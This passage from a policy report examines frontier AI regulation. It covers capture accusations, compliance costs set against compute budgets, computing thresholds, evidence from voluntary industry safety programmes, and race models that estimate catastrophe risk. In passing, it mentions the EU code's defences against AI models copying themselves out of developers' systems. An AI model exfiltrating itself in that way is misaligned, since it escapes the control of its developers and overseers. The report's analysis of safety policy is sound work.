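Other parts of the framework seem to go against Anthropic's interests. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a rigorous federal law, and says that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability. A company interested only in exclusive benefits would have asked for that protection. Anthropic would also bar the agency from favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to its test results or its models' dangerous capabilities, and would let developers challenge penalties in court. These safeguards would protect newcomers as much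 as Anthropic, which has had disputes with the government.

Critics have commercial interests too, so if such an interest discredits Amodei's argument, it also discredits theirs. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including those from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI start-ups and had announced that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. Mills mentions criticism from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer. Gomez may know better than most what rules would cost a company like his, but he also stands to gain if the rules are light.

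The critics also do not always object to the feature that would restrict entry most. Sacks has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, and approval under Hassabis's plan could become one. Yet Kahn reports that Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

As Wei and colleagues use the term, capture requires an outcome, and by early December 2026 no US law had put any of the three executives' plans into effect. The executives' influence on the debate is well documented, but the harm to the public is still a prediction. If Congress passes a law, researchers could compare its text with the published plans.

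The White House has not published its review framework, so companies outside the process cannot check whether any of the framework's terms came from their competitors. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model, and said of the voluntary process that "we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

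## Whether safety costs matter when computing costs are so large

Even a rule that incumbents wrote protects them only if it seriously burdens someone else. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) doubts that safety duties are a serious burden. Thomas wants start-ups that build new frontier models to belong to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. He argues that the costs of taking part "pale beside frontier-scale compute". A company that can raise $1 billion for computing is unlikely to give up because of the cost of an audit.

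Testing this argument requires figures for both computing and safety work, and the figures for computing are much better.

### What frontier computing costs

Developers spend far more on research than on training their finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

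Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's total and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's, or roughly $30 million each. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips.

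Leading developers' spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that total for the first half of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figures are company-wide totals, not the cost of developing a model.

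A single training run costs much less. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some leading models may have cost less than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

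Denain and Wu's method converts operations into dollars:

cost = C ÷ (s × u × 3,600) × p,

where C is the number of operations, s is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and p is the hourly rent of a chip. They use a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H800 chip. At the midpoints of their other assumptions (25 per cent of top speed and $2.25 an hour), 10²⁵ operations cost about $25 million and 10²⁶ about $250 million. Their less central assumptions would halve these figures or slightly more than double them.

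By this rough conversion, Anthropic advanced the frontier with some training runs that cost less than $250 million, but it also spent billions on research. Denain and Wu suggest that a newcomer who learns what works from the leaders could match their results for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

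### Which developers the laws cover

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises four laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers.

| Law | Who must comply | Duties likely to cost most | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, though the EU's AI Office can exempt a model or add one | Risk tests, outside evaluators, protection against theft, reports to the AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
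| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | From January 2027 |
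| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Under the revenue test, a start-up can train a very large model in the United States and still avoid most of the state duties. The EU sets no minimum revenue. Its code of practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

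The EU code also asks for the most testing. It says developers should use independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. They can skip the independent evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer", which probably helps developers with a series of similar models more than a company releasing its first. Illinois's audit is narrower because it checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

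### What compliance costs

Reliable public figures for the cost of complying with any of these laws do not seem to exist. The nearest official estimate is for a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required quarterly reports from companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), officials expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, about what a California study assumed for lawyers, that is about $33,000 a year per company.

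Industry groups said the estimate was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. These estimates are not strong evidence, because the chatbots' figures were guesses and the executive did not run a frontier developer. Official estimates can also be far off. Government auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

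All these figures cover only paperwork, and testing and security probably cost more. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay, so a developer that hired ten for safety work would spend $10 million a year on pay alone. Most FedRAMP approvals cost no more than $400,000, but the EU code calls for defences against outside attackers, dishonest staff and models copying themselves out of the developer's systems. The added cost depends on how much security a developer already has.

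The table compares safety costs of $1 million and $10 million with three training budgets and shows the largest training run each budget could buy under the midpoint assumptions above.

| Training budget | Largest run, in operations | Safety costs of $1 million | Safety costs of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | About 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 200% |
| $100 million | About 4 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 10% |
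| $1 billion | About 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.1% | 1% |

Thomas's argument works well for the $1 billion developer. The $5 million developer could not afford $10 million of safety work, but its model falls below the computing thresholds in all four laws, so it would face such costs mainly if it wanted a voluntary certificate or its customers demanded one. The $100 million developer is the difficult case. Its model would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's, and it might have to spend a tenth of its training budget on safety.

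Safety costs look smaller as a share of research spending than as a share of training budgets. Safety costs of $10 million would have been 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, about 5 per cent of what Z.ai spent and 7 per cent of what MiniMax spent. They would have been about a third of what each of the two Chinese companies spent on final training runs.

Investors care about profit, so neither comparison settles whether a newcomer would stay out. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and expects a profit of $200 million will not abandon the project over $10 million in safety costs, but one that expects $5 million might, even though those costs are only 1 per cent of its training budget.

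Penalties are small for the largest developers too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, equal to about 16 minutes of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. The RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). An incumbent could treat such fines as a business expense more easily than a start-up.

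### Why a fixed threshold catches smaller firms over time

A computing threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run of 10²⁵ operations that costs $25 million today would cost about $6 million in four years. The developer with a $5 million budget could then almost afford one.

More models will therefore cross the threshold. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, cites a January 2025 count of more than 20 models trained at the scale of GPT-4, or about 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

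Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. The year after, it would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below both the American and European thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore catch small firms with unremarkable models and still miss models as dangerous as today's best.

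Cheaper computing and better algorithms also weaken Thomas's argument as it applies to firms that follow the leaders. An older report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that together they cut the cost of training a model to a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, matching a $250 million model would cost $250,000 five years later. If safety costs stayed at $1 million, they would rise from 0.4 per cent of the training cost to 400 per cent.

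David Sacks has made this a central complaint against Anthropic. In October 2026 he warned that a bill written by the company, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The following month he argued that richer developers could absorb the fixed costs more easily. He has also claimed that the threshold is about 100 times below the level of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

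Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check this without other developers' figures.

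Sacks is right about the effect of a fixed computing threshold if it is the only test, but not if the bill keeps the revenue and spending limits from Anthropic's June framework.

Regulators can also revise a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using one only to identify models for closer examination, and updating it as technology and markets change. Updating is easier under New York's law than California's, because New York lets regulators write rules themselves, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature. Thomas would have the government supervisor revise the threshold rather than the industry body, since incumbents would want to set it in their own favor. But raising the threshold would let more efficient models fall below it, so Thomas wants to eventually replace it with a capability test.

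### Cost, delay and refusal

Comparing safety burdens with computing budgets only makes sense if money can meet those burdens. But a safety arrangement can also delay a newcomer or exclude it entirely.

A developer can pay a cost such as an audit fee if its investors expect to get their money back. The same is largely true of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so others may be able to rent some of the rest.

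A coalition can also reduce the burden on small firms by charging in proportion to computing spending. Thomas proposes to fund the industry body through a percentage charge on computing providers, which would pass it on to their customers. A 0.5 per cent charge would have cost OpenAI $25 million on its research computing in 2024, and MiniMax about $700,000 in its reported year. Each company would still have to pay for its own compliance staff.

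A developer can shorten delays by hiring people to prepare its documents, but it cannot make government testers work faster. The review under the June 2026 executive order can take 30 days, and the EU code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. If these reviews happened one after the other, they would take about two months.

Developers of open-weight models can avoid the American review, so a delay reduces closed models' lead over these free models. If a closed model is six months ahead of the best open-weight model, a 30-day wait before release uses up a sixth of its lead. A newcomer whose closed model is only two months ahead would lose half. The same review can therefore hurt a newcomer more than the market leader, even if neither pays a fee.

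Waiting is also expensive. At its reported rate, Z.ai would spend about $18 million on research computing in 30 days, more than 20 times the highest estimate of the proposed American reporting rule's yearly cost. Some of that computing would go towards its next model, so not all of the money would be lost. But the company would have to keep paying its bills without income from the model it is waiting to release.

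Refusal is different because no amount of money can overcome it. A company without a sponsor cannot get a facility clearance, and a security firm outside Project Glasswing could not pay to join. Thomas's own plan would refuse foreign developers a vote on the industry body's rules and a seat on its board, though they would have to follow those rules. This is partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. That is a good reason to keep a Chinese company away from tests of hacking ability, but the same exclusion would stop a French start-up such as Mistral from voting on an ordinary reporting rule.

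### Markets where computing costs are low

Many firms that use AI never train a frontier model, so they have no huge computing bill that would make safety costs small by comparison. A company selling to the government might rent someone else's model for $200,000 a year. A $400,000 security approval would cost twice as much as a year's computing, and the company could lose the contract while waiting for approval.

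The cost of compliance may hardly matter to a company that sells security products. Such a company could pass every safety audit and still lose customers to a competitor with access to a restricted model.

Open-weight models make entry cheaper because companies can build products on them without training a model from scratch. Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that this gives small firms access to advanced technology and shifts competition towards adapting models for particular uses. Safety costs for open-weight models therefore affect many companies besides the original developers.

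Thomas expects open-weight developers to have no incentive to comply with the rules, so the companies that deploy their models in the United States would pay for compliance and testing. If testing cost $100,000 per model, a small hosting company offering ten open-weight models would need $1 million, even though it has no training budget. Thomas's plan would reduce this problem with a public register of approved models. The supervisor could test models for the register at public expense, but if a model failed, whoever submitted it would pay for any retest.

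Companies that adapt existing models face legal uncertainty too. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the law's threshold counts the operations used in both the original training and later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A firm that spends $50,000 adapting a very large model may need a lawyer to determine whether it is a frontier developer. If it is, it must report serious incidents, though its low revenue would exempt it from most other duties.

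New York's legislators considered a more specific rule for adapted models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that covered distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one. A model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million. But the bill defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small firm with one distilled model would not have been a large developer.

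Such exemptions protect small firms from legal requirements but not from their customers' requirements. If banks and hospitals asked every AI supplier for the same safety certificate, a firm that had spent $50,000 on fine-tuning might face the same $1 million bill as a frontier developer. Customers could therefore shut out small AI firms that no safety law covers, much as websites dropped small vendors after the GDPR.

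## Whether rewards for members make firms behave more safely

A safety certificate that draws customers away from small firms would be easier to defend if it made the firms that hold it safer. Since the 1980s, factories, importers and other businesses have joined voluntary programmes that reward members, and researchers and government auditors have examined several of them. The effects are hard to measure, mainly because firms choose whether to join. If careful firms join, members will look safer even if the programme does nothing, and a useful programme can look harmful if firms with bad records join to improve their image.

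| Programme | Main reward | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical industry) | Better reputation | Adopting the trade association's codes | The company itself, with outside auditors since 2005 |
| ISO 14001 (environmental standard) | Better reputation | A system for managing environmental problems | Outside auditors, every year |
| Voluntary Protection Programs (US workplace safety) | No routine inspections | A good safety system and low injury rates | Government safety officials |
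| CTPAT (US customs) | Fewer cargo inspections and faster border lanes | Minimum security measures | Customs officials |

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Every member had to take part. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and reported its own progress. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by 2000.

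*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted toxic releases by how dangerous each chemical was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

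The evidence that members did worse is not conclusive. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. But King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made members improve faster. After it began, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions, so members could point to real progress that the programme may not have caused.

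Members seem to have received their reward anyway. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme.

Two later studies tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found higher pollution at members' plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. It relied on the fact that firms under pressure from regulators over pollution were more likely to join, and assumed that this pressure did not itself affect accidents. That assumption could be wrong if firms under pressure also improved their maintenance.

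If both results are right, the reason may be that an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. An AI coalition without penalties might similarly help its members protect their models from theft, which they already want to do, and have less effect on risks that mainly affect outsiders.

### ISO 14001 and the theory of clubs

The results for ISO 14001 are more favourable. The International Organization for Standardization launched this standard in 1996. To get a certificate, a site must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

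Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), explain the ISO standard's appeal using the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs. A club provides a benefit that many members can use at once but outsiders cannot. Here the benefit is the good name that comes with the ISO label, which one site can use without taking anything away from another. In return, members take costly steps that benefit the public and they would not have taken alone.

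A club of this kind can fail if too few firms think its good name is worth the duties of membership, or if members neglect those duties after joining. Such neglect is a form of free riding, and it eventually makes the club's name worthless for everyone.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US sites subject to air pollution rules, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They compared how long certified and uncertified sites spent breaking the rules in 2000 and 2001, adjusting for each site's estimated likelihood of becoming certified, earlier record, size and inspections. They concluded that certification reduced the time a site spent breaking the rules by about 25 days a year.

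That figure depends heavily on the adjustments. Potoski and Prakash report that, before adjustment, certified sites were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time on average and the others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. The adjustments enlarge the gap because they imply that the certified sites would have complied worse than similar sites if they hadn't been certified. That inference rests partly on the assumption that a site's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash also didn't know which other voluntary programmes the sites belonged to.

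In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members on average comply better with pollution rules and also pollute less, which are separate outcomes.

### Fewer inspections for safe workplaces

Governments can offer more tangible rewards than a good reputation. Since 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has exempted worksites in its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections. Inspectors still visit after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

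OSHA officials pointed out that members' injury rates were about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. But a site needed a below-average rate to join, so members would look safer even if membership changed nothing. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had paid for a survey of members, but fewer than half responded and nobody checked their answers.

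Some sites kept the reward after they stopped meeting the conditions. GAO looked at 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the program until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths. Another site kept its place in the top category despite seven serious violations related to a death.

A later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), similarly found that 236 of 1,834 participants, or 13 per cent, had above-average injury rates or citations for serious, wilful or repeat violations. Most stayed in the programme. OSHA's rules allowed a site with high injury rates to remain for up to six years.

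OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors and that the vast majority of members had exemplary safety systems. A small site's injury rate can rise by chance, which is a good reason to average several years before expelling it, but a weaker reason to keep exempting it from inspections in the meantime. An AI coalition could not wait six years, because a developer might release several generations of models in that time.

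The injury figures were unreliable. The auditors selected a sample of 63 on-site reviews, and 38 contained injury rates that differed by more than half from those in the employers' own annual reports. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's injury targets to pressure them not to report injuries. An AI coalition that rewarded developers for reporting few accidents would give them the same motive to hide accidents.

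The share of member worksites with about 100 workers or fewer rose from 28 per cent in 2003 to 39 per cent in 2008. This does not show that small firms found it easy to join, because a small worksite can belong to a large organisation. For example, 157 of the members in 2008 were post offices and other Postal Service facilities.

### Faster customs checks for trusted traders

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) began in November 2001. Importers, carriers and other businesses that meet its security requirements get fewer inspections and quicker processing at the border. Customs officials have often granted membership before checking whether a company does what it promised. According to GAO, they had validated the security of only about 10 per cent of certified members by November 2004. New members can still receive some benefits before validation.

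GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that 480 of almost 11,000 members had been involved in about 2,200 security incidents, such as drug smuggling, over five years. Those were about 1 per cent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, but the low share is poor evidence that members behave better, because the count left out incidents that members or field offices reported and customs inspects members less often. If two importers smuggle equally often, but officials open 4 per cent of the first importer's containers and 1 per cent of the second's, they will catch the second a quarter as often.

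Customs guidance called for a full investigation whenever a member was involved in an incident, but staff carried out only 35 in five years. They suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, according to records that GAO considered unreliable. One airline remained a member after a drug seizure in September 2021 and was involved in 37 more incidents before customs suspended it two years later. Customs reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of September.

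It was also unclear whether companies that met their commitments received the promised benefits. GAO reported in 2017 that data problems prevented customs from determining the extent to which members were receiving them. The 2026 audit lists members by type of business, not size, so it does not show whether small importers joined.

### Checks, expulsion and results

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes have impartial evaluation and some outside power to discipline members. King and Lenox give the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. In a detailed study, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered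 a shutdown. Its task was easier than an AI coalition's would be, because it dealt with few companies and regulation limited competition between them.

Responsible Care, which originally had no outside auditors, made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared changes at members' and non-members' facilities between 1996 and 2010. Using data on 1,136 facilities, they found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. This casts doubt on the idea that outside auditing explains why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care failed.

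Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Membership may also have reduced accidents before 2005, leaving less room for audits to reduce them further. Still, the result counts against the idea that outside audits are enough. Confirming that a company follows a code can't achieve much if the code requires little.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) states that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017 while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 per cent. These industry figures don't show whether membership makes firms behave more safely, because the report does not compare members with non-members.

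The power to expel members is not enough either, since OSHA and the customs service both had it and often did not use it. The studies also do not show that rewards must depend on measured results. ISO 14001 has the best evidence of success, and it requires a management system, not lower emissions or a clean legal record. The OSHA programme set a target for results, but its officials tolerated missed targets and bad data. The strongest case is for checks by someone who can discover a failure and is willing to act on it, although no study has isolated the effect of that combination.

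### Conditional benefits and closed membership

An exclusive benefit is conditional if a firm must behave in a certain way to get and keep it. A coalition can offer a conditional benefit to every firm that meets the condition, or refuse some of them. The free-rider argument supports setting a condition, but not refusing firms that meet it.

ISO 14001 is open to any firm, including those with poor records. Potoski and Prakash repeated their analysis using only sites that had always complied in the past. Among these sites, certification reduced time out of compliance by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for all sites. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it does not support the view that a club works better if it admits only firms that already behave well. Open membership still did not make joining equally easy for all firms. Larger sites were more likely to get certified,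 perhaps because they could spread the cost over more production.

Club theory offers one argument for keeping a coalition small. Potoski and Prakash note that a label does little to distinguish its holders once everyone has it. Their study cannot show how serious this problem is, because only 4 per cent of the sites they studied had a certificate.

Suppose customers who insist on a safety certificate bring in $200 million a year in profit, which certified firms share equally. A firm gains $200 million if it is the only one certified, but only $20 million if ten are. All ten would accept a safety duty that costs each firm $5 million a year. If the duty costs each firm $60 million, at most three can profit from accepting it.

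Even then, the coalition does not need to turn away a fourth firm with the same costs, because that firm would lose money by joining. If the fourth firm could do the same safety work for $40 million, it would want to join, and one of the first three would probably leave. Refusing it would protect an incumbent without increasing the number of firms that accept the duty. A limit is easier to justify if members must pay most of the cost in advance, because firms may hesitate to pay if they expect later members to reduce their share of the reward.

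Other rewards keep their value as more firms join. A factory exempt from routine inspections saves the same staff time no matter how many other factories are exempt. With these rewards, the number of people available to check members is more likely to limit membership. OSHA gave its regional offices targets for adding new sites, and membership doubled between 2003 and 2008. Several regional administrators told GAO that further growth would be difficult with the staff they had. CTPAT had 157 staff in 2025, or one for about every 70 members.

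A coalition with too few inspectors could put qualified applicants on a waiting list instead of refusing them. It could also use private auditors, as ISO 14001 does, so that the number of auditors can grow with the number of members. But if members choose and pay these auditors, the coalition will have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP.

Testing whether a coalition's rewards work also requires data on firms outside it. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because US law made both report their toxic releases. If AI developers reported accidents only to their own coalition, nobody could make the same comparison.

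## Whether fewer frontier developers would be safer

If developers cut corners because they fear being overtaken, a coalition that shut out newcomers might make its members more careful. Several formal models support this view, but they rest on assumptions that nobody has tested in AI. There is some empirical evidence from banking, where economists have argued for decades about whether protection from competition makes banks safer.

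### A race in which the winner sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

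A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by dropping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team's expected gain is εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its lower safety makes a disaster more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so each team takes fewer precautions as the number of teams grows.

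The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- If they know nothing, it is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.
- If each knows only its own capability, it is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)k] when μ is below k, and kⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise, where k = en − e + 1.
- If everyone knows everything, it is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. Otherwise, add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins and sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

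The table applies these formulas with μ = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, fewer teams and less hostility between them reduce the danger, while teams' knowledge of their own or their rivals' capabilities increases it. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

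Extra teams can also make the race safer. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

### Removing a competitor or binding all of them

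The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will follow. If they learn this too slowly, they may keep developing until disaster strikes. Knowledge about rivals can therefore reduce the danger when firms have time to act on it. However, firms that only partly trust each other may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

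Frontier developers may race even if there are only two of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and resume development as safety research advances. Both race if the danger is low, and the leader holds back if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced AI models for a while.

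Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares removing a developer with binding all of them. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable. It accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the accumulated danger by at least

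Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that depends on winning. With three labs the threshold is 8.3 per cent. It falls to 0.25 per cent if there is only one lab, or if a common rule sets the pace for all three.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
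|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 81% |
| Three labs race | 75% |
| Three labs, but one slows to the ideal common pace | 57% |
| Three labs race, each spending 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Two labs race | 53% |
| Three labs race, but a lead matters half as much | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Three labs under the ideal common rule | 6% |

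Removing one of three labs thus helps about as much as making all three spend a quarter of their computing on safety. The ideal common rule helps far more, but it would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69, a much longer delay than developers have offered. A rule limited to 12 months helps only slightly more than removing a lab, though it leaves three competitors in the market.

These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. In the main version of the model, adding a lab increases the danger only if it changes how fast the labs go. If each lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

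In other models, competition has more mixed effects. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a product now or test it first. Both may release too early to gain the advantage of being first. But each may also wait to see whether the other's product proves dangerous, so that fewer products reach the market than would be best for the two firms together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition makes firms that build on another company's model invest more in safety, but reduces the profits that fund this investment. That result is about firms that build on a model, so it does not show that frontier developers would behave the same way.

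### Banks with more to lose

The idea that protected firms are more careful has a long history in banking. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why US deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after working well for most of fifty years. Insurance had always given banks a reason to gamble, because it covered depositors' losses. Keeley argued that banks had been cautious while their charters, or permits to operate, brought high profits that they did not want to lose, and that competition then made the charters less valuable. He tested this in a 1988 working paper on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

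*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models the argument. A bank can lend prudently or gamble on loans that pay more if they succeed but have a lower expected return. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank.

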